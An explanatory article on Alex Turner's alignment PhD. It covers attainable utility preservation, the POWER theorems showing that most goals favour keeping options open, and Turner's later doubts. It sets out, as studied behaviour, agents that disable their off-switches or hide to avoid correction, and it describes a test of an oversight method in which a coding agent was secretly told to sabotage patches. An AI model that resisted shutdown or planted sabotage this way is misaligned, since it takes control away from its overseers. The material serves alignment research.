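# Alex Turner's alignment PhD and his retrospective on it

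## How the PhD came about and what the thesis contains

Alex Turner is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make capable AI systems act in line with human purposes. From 2016 to 2022 he did a PhD in computer science at Oregon State University, most of it under Prasad Tadepalli. He studied how to keep an AI agent from causing side effects, meaning changes that nobody asked it to make and nobody thought to penalise. He also studied why agents with very different goals might all try to gain power. He finished his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2022. In the middle of that year he published an essay, *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, listing the mistakes he thought he had made. He has since criticised the thesis work more sharply than he did in the essay.

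### From computational chemistry to AI safety

Turner began his PhD in autumn 2016. His first adviser was Alan Fern, whom he thanks in the thesis for support through a "rocky first year". His early research was in computational chemistry.

Turner described the change in *Swimming upstream* (2018). In January 2018 he had just finished the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, and was curious about AI safety. He came across a summer internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Applicants needed a strong mathematical background, which he doubted he had, and a research proposal, though he hadn't yet read any results in the field. He opened *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that lists open problems, and started work on the one that interested him most.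 After about twenty minutes of thinking, he had an idea. He distrusted it because a newcomer's first idea is usually either old or wrong, so he wrote code to try to break it. The proposal he sent to CHAI was for "Whitelist Learning", a first attempt at the problem of side effects that he soon replaced.

CHAI accepted him, so he had to decide what to do about the rest of his degree. His adviser at the time disagreed with him about the importance of preparing safety measures for more advanced agents. Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, had already asked him why he was working on molecules if he cared about AI. But he was a second-year student in a paid research position, and if he left it, he had no promise of funding after the summer. If no other professor would take him on, he might have to give up the degree, go into serious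 debt, or both. He asked AI safety researchers at universities and institutes for advice. He also ran a pre-mortem, imagining that a year had passed and he had to explain why the switch had been a terrible move. He decided to switch, and in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* he says that thinking "I'd rather get expelled than not do" the internship gave him the courage to find a new adviser.

The new adviser was Tadepalli, whom Turner thanks for trusting him to follow his own research directions "even before their sense was apparent". At CHAI he was to work under Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who later co-wrote the paper behind the first chapter of the thesis. Every CHAI intern pursued their own project, with a PhD student as mentor from the start to publication, according to CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019). Money also stopped being a worry. Turner names four benefactors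 in the thesis: Oregon State, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Effective Altruism and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The last three fund or support work on risks to humanity's future, among other things.

Turner's alignment PhD was the last four years of a six-year degree, and his retrospective covers only those four. He says he left out the first two because they would have made the section on mistakes far too long.

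### The alignment problem as Turner put it in 2022

Turner opens the thesis with two imagined futures. In one, small firms everywhere run machine learning systems that compete for people's money and attention as hard as Facebook does now, until there are thousands of these systems and nobody can remove them. In the other, researchers reward agents for completing a wide range of tasks, but the agents learn goals that only correlated with reward during training, such as staying alive and gaining resources. The agents collude, and the researchers miss it because they cannot interpret what happens inside a large neural network. Turner uses these stories, neither of which he expects to come true in detail, to illustrate the *AI alignment problem*, which is how to design capable and powerful AIs whose aims agree with human purposes.

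He then replies to five common reactions, supposing that people have learned to build superhuman agents that optimise some objective function. One reaction is that such a smart AI would know what we wanted. He answers that it may well know and still not do it. He borrows an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an agent whose only objective is to prove a mathematical conjecture does best by turning the whole planet into computing hardware. The agent could predict that people would object, but its objective doesn't take their objections into account.

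Turner appeals to instrumental convergence to answer the possible objection that nobody would choose such a narrow objective. This is the hypothesis that most goals are best served by the same means, such as staying active and gaining resources. An agent can't prove theorems or make coffee once someone has switched it off, so nearly any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. Turner gives the same answer to people who say we could simply turn off a misbehaving AI, and adds that if we can think of doing that, a smarter agent can prepare for it.

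Turner agrees that AI in 2022 posed no danger of takeover, but he does not find the idea ridiculous for a system that thinks far faster than a brain and can run thousands of copies of itself. He thinks complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, does not rule it out, since humans are physically possible intelligences too and some have come close to conquering the world. He also argues against waiting until the technology exists. Cars came before seatbelts, he notes, and people died because of the delay but the world did not end, whereas nobody can learn from an extinction by trial and error. He adds that the research may take many years, and that a laboratory with a working but unsafe system would have strong reasons to deploy it anyway.

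Much of this depends on the opening assumption that a future AI will maximise one fixed objective. If that does not describe the AI well, we can learn little about it from Minsky's example, and the argument about the off switch needs to be reworked. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk, Turner himself said that maximisation seemed an unnatural frame for producing the properties we want from a very powerful AI, and that it does not fit human beings and their goals very well either. He was doubting maximisation as a way to build a safe agent, though, and in the thesis he still described the dangerous agent as a maximiser.

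In the introduction, Turner also wrote that he saw about a 70% chance of intelligent but unaligned AI wiping out humanity within the next fifty years, unless the field of AI changed course. This was his personal view in May 2022, and it doesn't follow from any theorem in the thesis. He says he won't lay out the full case for it and refers readers to books by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell. The estimate may not capture his mood that summer very well, since he describes himself in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* as "relatively optimistic" about alignment.

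### States, rewards and values

Throughout the thesis, Turner uses concepts from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns which actions earn it reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward at each step.

In a simple example, a robot is at the door of a room with a window on the far side and a vase in the middle of the floor. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. This room has four states: the robot is at the door, halfway round the edge, at the window with the vase whole, or at the window with the vase broken. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state. At the door it can wait, start round the edge, or drive straight across, which saves one step but breaks the vase. From halfway round it goes on to the window, and once at the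 window, it stays there.

A *reward function* gives a number to each state. Suppose the designers want the robot at the window but forget about the vase. They assign 1 to both window states and 0 to the other two. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step the robot must wait for it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 the step after that.

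The *optimal value* of a state is the most discounted reward that any policy can collect starting from there:

$$V^*_R(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward function, $\pi$ is a policy and $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance, though nothing in this room is random. An *optimal policy* reaches this maximum from every state. At the window, the robot collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Halfway round the edge, it gets no reward now and reaches the window one step later, so the value there is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

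The *Q-value* belongs to a state and an action together. It is the value of taking that action once and acting optimally ever after:

$$Q^*_R(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. At the door, driving straight across has a Q-value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going round has 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Waiting also has 8.1, because after a wasted step the robot can still drive straight across. The optimal policy therefore breaks the vase. A more patient robot would break it too: the gap between driving across and going round works out as exactly $\gamma$, so the short way wins at any discount factor above zero.

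In the same room, if the reward function instead gives 1 to every state in which the vase is whole, the robot can get 10 from the door, by waiting forever or by going round the vase. From the window, with the vase broken, it can get 0. Breaking the vase was the best move for the goal the designers wrote down, but it made it impossible to earn any more reward for a goal they might well have meant. An agent's *attainable utility* for a goal is the most reward it could still gain for that goal from its current state. Turner based his approach to side effects on tracking how this quantity changes.

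### The five chapters

Chapters 1 to 3 are about side effects. Turner gives the example of a robot that kicks a credit card under the fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalise kicking credit cards. Designers could not list every such mishap, so he asks whether they can instead penalise an agent's impact on the world in general.

Chapter 1 is the paper *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, published in 2020 at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. It introduces attainable utility preservation (AUP), Turner's method of penalising an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals. Chapter 2, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, was a 2020 spotlight paper at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. It extends AUP from tiny grids to larger worlds that follow the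 rules of Conway's Game of Life. Chapter 3, *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, is a 2022 preprint that treats the problem as a game in which the human tells the AI its real objective only after the AI has begun to act.

Chapters 4 and 5 are about power. Turner wrote *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2021 NeurIPS spotlight paper, with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Tadepalli. It contains his proof that in a range of MDPs, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*, accepted by NeurIPS in 2022, extends the result to many suboptimal ways of making decisions.

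Turner began studying power-seeking to explain a result from his side-effects work. In the experiments behind chapter 1, he generated the other goals at random, so they carried no information about what the designers wanted. Yet an agent that preserved its ability to achieve them also tended to avoid the damage that people would mind. On AXRP, Filan asked why random goals should be related to the right one. Turner replied that when he wrote the paper in 2019, he had only an intuition that the ability to do one thing often goes along with the ability to do another. For example, an agent that dies can do neither, and an agent that gets faster can probably do both better. He had no formal account of this, and said he wrote the power-seeking paper to find out what in the structure of the world makes these abilities go together.

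That question leads to instrumental convergence. If some events raise or lower an agent's ability to achieve nearly every goal, then agents with nearly any goal have reason to seek or avoid those events. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner says he had felt that instrumental convergence ought to be provable, that it was a mystery to him in 2019, and that it no longer was by the end of his PhD.

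The power-seeking theory then grew larger than the work it came from. The thesis has about sixty pages of main text and nearly two hundred pages of appendices, all but about twenty of which contain proofs and further results on MDPs and power. Turner offers a method for reducing an agent's impact and an explanation of why power-seeking may be hard to prevent. Despite the title, he does not offer a reliable way to prevent power-seeking, as he says in the introduction.

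### After the thesis

Turner moved from Oregon to Berkeley for a postdoc at CHAI and later became a research scientist at Google DeepMind. He left the company on 9 June 2026 over an April deal with the Pentagon. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) describes the deal, which allows the military to use Google's technology. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026), Turner wrote that he had not joined another AI company, and the outlet Transformer, which published the article, described him as an independent alignment researcher.

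## Penalising an agent for changing what it could achieve

The idea behind AUP is to measure an event's impact by how much it changes what an agent can achieve. Earlier proposals measured an agent's impact by how much it changed the physical world. Turner explains the difference with the example of a bomb, which moves as much matter in an empty desert as in a city, though hardly anyone cares unless it ruins people's lives. He developed the idea in a sequence of essays called *Reframing Impact*, and in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* he still thought the sequence had correctly captured what people mean by "impact".

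Turner treats the design of a reward function as a game with many rounds. In each round, the designers write down a goal, the agent pursues it, and the designers correct the goal if they notice a mistake. They can easily correct a factory robot that goes to the wrong place, but if it breaks an expensive machine, it may no longer be able to do well by the corrected goal. Nobody knows the correct goal in the first round, so AUP makes the agent preserve its ability to pursue a set of other goals, in the hope that this also preserves its ability to pursue the correct one. For example, spilling paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and the correct goal may well be one of them.

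### The formula

The designers supply the ordinary reward function $R$, a finite set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, and an action $\varnothing$ that consists of doing nothing. The penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

Each term compares the most reward the agent could get for one auxiliary goal after acting with the most it could get after doing nothing for a step. If the only auxiliary goal in the room with the vase is keeping the vase whole, the robot can still get the full reward of 10 after waiting at the door or going round the edge. Driving straight across has a Q-value of 1, since the robot collects the reward for its present state and nothing afterwards. The penalty is therefore 0 for going round and 9 for driving across.

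These numbers depend on arbitrary units. If the designers multiply an auxiliary reward function by 100, the best policy for it stays the same but the penalty grows a hundredfold. Turner therefore divides by

$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

which is the total the agent could achieve across the auxiliary goals if it began by doing nothing. This works only if the auxiliary rewards are positive. Designers can also use the penalty of some mild action as the yardstick. The agent then maximises the AUP reward, which is the task reward minus a weighted and rescaled penalty:

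$$R(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \text{Penalty}(s,a) \,/\, \text{Scale}(s)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid impact. In the door example, the scale is 10, so the robot's penalty is $0.9\lambda$ for driving across and zero for going round. Turner loosely interprets $\lambda$ as how much the designers doubt $R$. He suggests starting with a high $\lambda$ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, so that any early errors come from doing too little.

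If reaching the goal ends the episode, $\lambda$ also has an upper limit. The agent can earn no auxiliary reward after the episode ends, so finishing incurs the full scaled penalty of $\lambda$. A goal worth 1 then yields a net reward of $1 - \lambda$, and the agent never finishes if $\lambda$ is above 1.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proved in *Conservative Agency*, an earlier version of the thesis's first chapter, that an agent can learn all this as it goes. Q-learning, a standard method for estimating Q-values from experience, converges on the AUP reward even though the agent starts before it has finished learning the auxiliary Q-values.

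### What to compare with

An impact measure needs a baseline. If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, the measure penalises the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If the baseline is the state the world would be in had the agent never acted, the measure can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that is carrying it to destruction. Had the robot never acted, the vase would be in pieces, so the measure penalises the robot at every step for which the vase stays whole. The robot's best plan is to rescue the vase, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt.

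Turner instead makes a new comparison at each step between acting and not acting, which he calls the *stepwise inaction* baseline. The robot is penalised once for the rescue, and afterwards it can leave the vase alone without penalty.

The absolute value in the formula is harder to justify, because it penalises the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Designers would presumably welcome an agent that got better at the correct goal, but they also need to remain able to correct it. Suppose the agent predicts that if it does nothing, someone will switch it off. Hiding in the factory would leave it far more able to pursue its auxiliary goals than being switched off would. A rule that penalised only losses would not discourage this, but the absolute value penalises the gain in ability that comes from escaping. The agent has no reason to switch itself off either, since a large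 loss of ability would also be penalised.

Turner demonstrates a weakness of the stepwise baseline with an off-switch. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step at which the agent is on, and the agent will shut down unless it disables the switch at the first or second step. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth $1/(1-\gamma) = 250$, because the agent then stays on for ever. Turner puts the value of waiting one step at $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 249$, because the agent can still disable the switch at the second step. The penalty is the difference of 1, or about 0.004 after division by the scale. (If the reward attaches to states, as it did in the room with the vase, waiting one step loses nothing and the penalty is zero.) An agent that never acted would be switched off, with a value of 0, so disabling the switch changes the value the agent can achieve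 by 250, and the penalty reflects almost none of that change.

The error comes from the definition of a Q-value, which assumes that after the first step the agent does whatever is best for the auxiliary goal. Here, that means disabling the switch one step later. Turner fixes this by comparing two longer *rollouts*, or simulated futures: one in which the agent disables the switch and then does nothing for several steps, and one in which it does nothing throughout. The agent ends the first rollout on, with a value of 250, and the second off, with a value of 0, so the penalty is now 250. This fix requires the agent to have a model of its world good enough to run these simulations.

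### Five small worlds

Turner and his co-authors tested AUP in five gridworlds, tiny environments in which an agent moves from cell to cell. Each contained one opportunity for a side effect:

- In Options, the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it.
- In Damage, a human paces across the agent's path.
- In Correction, the agent can reach the goal only if it first disables its off-switch, so the best outcome is not to reach it.
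- Offset is the vase on the conveyor belt.
- In Interference, a pallet is on its way to a human, and the agent should let it arrive.

An episode lasted at most 20 steps. The agent received 1 for completing its task, and the experimenters privately deducted 2 if it caused the side effect. By default they used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The discount factor was 0.996 and $\lambda$ was 0.67.

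They then changed one design choice at a time. The comparison included relative reachability, a method by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. An agent passes if it achieves the best available outcome.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
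| AUP without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalising losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Ordinary Q-learning | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The theory predicts these failures. With the never-acted baseline, the agent put the vase back on the belt. With the starting-state baseline, it went out of its way to stop the pallet. The agent penalised only for losses disabled its off-switch. So did the "model-free" version, which learns from experience without simulating futures and so had to use the one-step penalty. It left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1, and at that setting it would never complete a task.

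More surprisingly, five random auxiliary goals were enough in Options. If the ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to the ability to achieve another, the experimenters would have had to generate an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble the correct goal.

This doesn't show that AUP is a better idea than relative reachability. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalised gains as well as losses, and they attributed AUP's advantage to those design choices. They did expect AUP to scale better, because relative reachability has to consider every pair of states and AUP needs only one Q-function per auxiliary goal. The tests were also easy, because each world had only a few dozen states, the planning agents had a perfect model of it, and the experimenters had picked out in advance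 the one thing that could go wrong.

### SafeLife

The second chapter of the thesis moves to a much harder setting. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, and simple patterns can develop chaotically. SafeLife, a test suite by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, puts an agent in this world. The agent can move, create or destroy neighbouring cells, or do nothing. It is rewarded for building grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile green patterns, which the reward function ignores. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells are, at the end of an episode, from where they would have been without the agent.

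SafeLife has billions of states, too many for an agent to learn Q-values for a goal that gives each state its own random reward. Turner instead had the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and used its observations to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input. The autoencoder reduced each observation to a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. Turner did not choose this reward for any connection to green cells. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for it and the remaining 3.9 million training on the AUP reward. The main comparison was with an agent trained on the ordinary reward alone. Both agents used PPO, a standard training algorithm.

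Of the four tasks, AUP did best on append-spawn, where new yellow cells keep appearing at random. It earned 111% of PPO's reward with 39% of the side effects. On append-still-easy, the simplest building task, it ended with 27.8% of PPO's side effects and also overtook PPO on reward. The 27.8% figure may overstate how much AUP reduced side effects, because in a separate sweep of settings on the same task, the default version kept 98% of PPO's reward with just over half the side effects.

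The other two results are weaker. On prune-still-easy, where the agent removes red cells, AUP matched PPO's reward but cut side effects by only a quarter. On append-still, which has more green cells to avoid, 63% of the side effects remained and AUP earned less reward than PPO. A cruder method, which penalised every difference from the initial state, caused fewer side effects than AUP on both tasks but earned less reward. But on append-spawn, where the world changes by itself, the agent trained with this method wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

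AUP can reduce side effects in a large and chaotic world without anyone telling the agent what to avoid, sometimes without hurting performance on the task. It isn't clear why it works as well as it does with one arbitrary goal. Turner suspected that destroying a pattern lowers the agent's prospects for a wide range of goals, so the loss shows up in almost any single goal. If so, adding goals should do no harm, yet performance got worse with four or eight. He couldn't explain this result, which was the reverse of what he had found in the gridworlds. He also tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. The method offers no protection during training, when an agent can still make harmful mistakes.

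### When the real goal arrives late

In Chapter 3, Turner looks for the problem that AUP solves. He describes a two-player game in which the AI starts with only a probability distribution over the possible reward functions. Until the human reveals the true one, the AI should balance the average reward over the possible goals against POWER, a measure of its average ability to achieve goals, which the next section defines. If the human has a fixed chance $p$ of revealing the goal at each step, the weight on POWER is the odds $p/(1-p)$, which corresponds to $\lambda$. This weight shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches zero, but Turner writes that it grows without limit, and infers that an agent should be more cautious when it expects a late correction. He tested AUP by revealing one of 1,000 random goals at step ten. AUP beat an ordinary agent on 78% of the goals in Options but only 49% in Damage,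 and he was unsure why.

The game does not quite justify AUP, because the AI in the game benefits from gaining abilities, while AUP penalises it for doing so. Turner warns that an agent that maximises its own power may stop people from correcting it. He had not derived AUP or any other existing method as a solution to the game, and he called the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science".

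### "Pointless for AGI alignment"

Around the time he finished the thesis, Turner gave up on AUP as a way to make advanced AI safe. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, he lists it among his achievements but calls it "pointless for AGI alignment" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities). He still thought it was cool that preserving the ability to pursue one random objective could produce cautious behaviour in a complicated environment.

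A reader asked in the comments why it was pointless, and Turner gave three reasons. First, any scheme of this kind relies on knowing how to turn a training reward function into stable motives inside the trained system. Rewarding an agent for leaving vases alone doesn't guarantee that it will come to care about leaving them alone. Turner thought that if researchers knew how to bring that about, they could do much more exciting things with the knowledge than build low-impact agents. Second, he wanted an AI that could do something really important and helpful, which a low-impact agent might be unable to do. Third, he expected impact measures to make a system much less competitive.

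Another commenter disagreed, saying they could see real cases where adding an AUP term to a reward function would make the resulting AI more aligned, and that a tool can be useful without solving every problem. The commenter guessed that Turner's verdict came from his interest in "pivotal acts", single interventions large enough to change humanity's prospects. A third person, who had also moved on from impact measures, agreed with Turner that they were not very useful for alignment, except for clearing up confusion.

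The first of Turner's reasons seems the strongest, but it applies to nearly every method that works through a training reward, and it is weaker against agents like the gridworld planners, which calculated the penalty each time they chose an action. The SafeLife results are some evidence against his last reason, since AUP lost little or no reward on three of the four tasks, but they fall far short of showing that an AI company could afford to use it. The commenter's defence is compatible with most of what Turner said, since an AUP term might make a particular system safer and still contribute almost nothing to the problem he cared about.

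By October 2024, Turner had another reason to doubt the work's relevance. As a student he had expected AGI to take longer and to come from robotics and reinforcement learning in simulated worlds. Instead, AI systems learned language and, with it, human concepts. He found it hard to imagine a robot with a language model inside it that knew its owner wanted a clean room and still smashed the vases to clean it faster. It might break them because it failed to predict the effects of its actions, but that would be a lack of competence. He saw a possible use for AUP in agents built on language models, which should check with their users before doing anything drastic, but he added that perhaps people could just ask the agents to check in, and they would.

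### Later uses

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents the closest method so far to the use Turner had in mind. It keeps the AUP penalty but replaces the Q-values with scores from a panel of overseers, such as small language models, and compares each proposed action with a safe default. It also raises $\lambda$ after a violation and lowers it after safe behaviour, which keeps the long-run rate of violations close to a target the user sets. In a test on real software bugs, a coding agent had secret instructions to plant a vulnerability in about half of its most thorough patches. With a target of 5%, the system accepted a sabotaged patch 5.0% of the time, compared with 55% without oversight.

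This version avoids Turner's worry about training, because the penalty applies when the system picks an action. His worry about competitiveness remains, since at the 5% target the agent fixed 14.3% of the bugs, compared with 29% when unconstrained and 12% when it always took the safe default. Overman and Bayati also note that controlling a long-run rate is a poor defence against very rare catastrophes.

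Other researchers have changed different parts of the formula. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces the trade-off that $\lambda$ governs with a ranking of five objectives. It places an AUP-style penalty above the task, so that no amount of task reward can justify a larger impact. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps Turner's stepwise baseline but penalises only negative changes. In the gridworlds, that choice led an agent to disable its off-switch, though it is a natural one for an agent meant to avoid harm.

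*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper about training neural networks to care for someone else, makes a more basic complaint. It points out that AUP protects the agent's own options. The pacing human in Damage was safe because running into people changed what the agent could achieve, and the formula has no term for what the human could achieve.

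## Proving that most goals reward keeping options open

To explain why preserving random goals made an agent careful, Turner needed a way to measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in general. He started from a view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and he turned it into a formula that he called POWER:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

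Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the optimal value of state $s$, the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from there. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets that reward for its current state whatever it does next. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over reward functions drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. Without the fraction in front, the result would usually grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1. The fraction converts it to a reward per step, so an agent that can earn at most $r$ at every later step has a POWER of exactly $r$.

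Suppose an agent stands at a fork between two corridors of equal length. The left corridor ends in a single final state, and the right one ends in a choice of two. Once the agent enters a final state, it stays there and collects that state's reward forever. The final states' rewards are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1, and every other state gives 0.

At the head of the left corridor, the agent gets an average reward of 1/2. At the head of the right corridor, it can pick the larger of two random rewards. The chance that both are below $x$ is $x^2$, so the larger one averages $\int_0^1 x \cdot 2x\,dx = 2/3$. The POWER of the two positions is therefore 1/2 and 2/3. These figures are exact if the final states are one step away, or in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the final states are $k$ steps away, discounting multiplies both figures by $\gamma^{k-1}$, and the right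 corridor still has a third more POWER.

However, the result depends on $\mathcal{D}$. If the only possible goal is to reach the left final state, the left corridor has all the POWER and the right one has none. Turner points out that even the state of being switched off has the greatest possible POWER if the agent's only goal is to be there. He therefore looked for a result that did not depend on a particular distribution.

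### Counting reward functions

Take three different rewards, say 10, 5 and 0, and assign them to the three final states in every possible way:

| Left end | First right end | Second right end | Better corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Going right is better in four cases out of six. Turner's proof in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* uses a symmetry that holds for any rewards, including those inside the corridors. Suppose going left is strictly better under some reward function. Swapping the two corridors' rewards cell by cell, and the left end's reward with that of the first right end, moves everything that made left better to the right, so going right becomes strictly better. The swap can be undone, so it never turns two different functions into the same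 one. At least as many reward functions therefore favour right as favour left.

Turner defines "most reward functions" using orbits. A reward function's *orbit* is the set of all functions that assign the same rewards to the states in any order. Most reward functions favour going right if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly prefer right as strictly prefer left. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", since an even split is enough. But when the right side offers strictly more options than the left, right has a strict majority in at least some orbits.

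The environment must be symmetric in the sense that the right side contains a copy of the left, so that swapping pairs of states matches everything the agent could do on the left with something it could do on the right. The timing must match too, which is why the corridors are equally long. If the right one were longer, an impatient agent might go left to get a reward sooner.

Few environments contain such exact copies, so Turner also proved a result for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. This average depends only on where the agent ends up, whether it stays in one state or goes round a loop for ever, so the length of the corridor doesn't matter. If one set of these endings contains a copy of another set, most reward functions make it optimal to end up in the larger one. Irregular randomness in the environment can still break the symmetry.

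The result about shutdown follows from this. Models of an agent's task often represent shutdown as a terminal state, one that the agent can never leave, so entering it rules out every other ending. If there are at least two other states where the agent could stay forever, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being switched off. The same reasoning implies that a robot will tend not to idle forever at one particular spot in a room, though it may still pass through that spot, which it can't do with shutdown.

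Turner illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost is just to the player's left, going left leads to one "game over" screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. Turner keeps the game's rules but ignores its usual score, and finds that most reward functions favour staying alive.

In the thesis itself, Turner shows that the claim in the title *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* has exceptions. He gives an environment in which seeking POWER is suboptimal for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a few reward functions with very high values can raise it, whereas a claim about "most" reward functions counts each one equally.

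The symmetry argument also helps explain AUP. Turner showed that when the auxiliary goals are random, the AUP penalty tends to be larger if an action removes more of the agent's options. He still listed why AUP works at all as the most obvious question he had left unanswered.

### Agents that are not optimal

Real AI systems rarely find an optimal policy, so in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli replaced the optimal agent with any rule that uses a parameter, such as a reward function, to make a choice.

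They call a rule *retargetable* from left to right if, whenever some parameter makes it favour left, rearranging the parameter makes it favour right. A reward maximiser at the fork meets this condition. An agent that ignores its reward function and picks one of the three final states at random also meets it, because it goes right two times out of three and so never favours left. An agent that always goes left, regardless of its reward function, does not.

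The 2022 paper also gives a lower bound on how strong the tendency is. Suppose that for each parameter favouring left, there are $n$ rearrangements that make the rule favour right, and that no two of these ever give the same result. Then in every orbit, parameters that favour right outnumber those that favour left by at least $n$ to one. At the fork, the agent can swap the left reward with either of the right ones, so $n$ is 2, which gives the four cases against two in the table. With a thousand final states on the right, the ratio would be a thousand to one.

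Turner applied this to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. He asked whether an agent would have left the first room by step 1,000. If the agent maximises a reward that depends on the last screen it sees, $n$ is very large, because the agent can reach far more screens outside the room than inside it.

People don't write reward functions that give every screen an arbitrary number, so Turner repeated the analysis with rewards that depend only on how many of each item the agent holds. That leaves four numbers to rearrange, and $n$ falls to 3.

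For an agent that has to learn, the result depends on how good the training algorithm is. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, could not get out of the first room no matter how the items were rewarded. An algorithm that explores far enough to find a sword in another room can be redirected by swapping the rewards for the key and the sword. Turner inferred that better training methods are more retargetable, and that agents will tend to seek power as those methods improve. He said agents in 2022 were not dangerous because they could not yet learn such complicated plans.

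Whether an agent tends to survive depends on what the parameter redirects. Suppose an agent has five possible actions and four of them kill it. If its decision rule is retargetable only over immediate actions, it will usually choose one of those four. It tends to survive only if the parameter redirects it towards later outcomes, most of which require it to be alive. Turner says his results do not cover agents that are retargetable only over immediate actions, or agents that are not retargetable at all. He adds that power-seeking need not be a worry if the AI is aligned, since we would want a helpful robot to avoid breaking down.

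### Rewards and goals

Turner published his own main objection within about two months of the thesis. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that training an agent with a reward does not make the reward its goal. In the training methods he had in mind, the reward determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces the behaviour that preceded it. In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens whatever in the robot's network led it to recognise rubbish, pick it up and throw it away. The robot may later understand that it could get reward by pressing the button, but nothing in its training has made it care about that.

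Mathematical results guarantee that some learning algorithms reach the optimal policy, but only if the agent explores thoroughly. Turner thought these guarantees were irrelevant to practical systems, because an AI in the real world that tried every action would soon destroy itself. "I did my PhD on RL theory, and I still believed it," he wrote of the idea that agents try to maximise reward.

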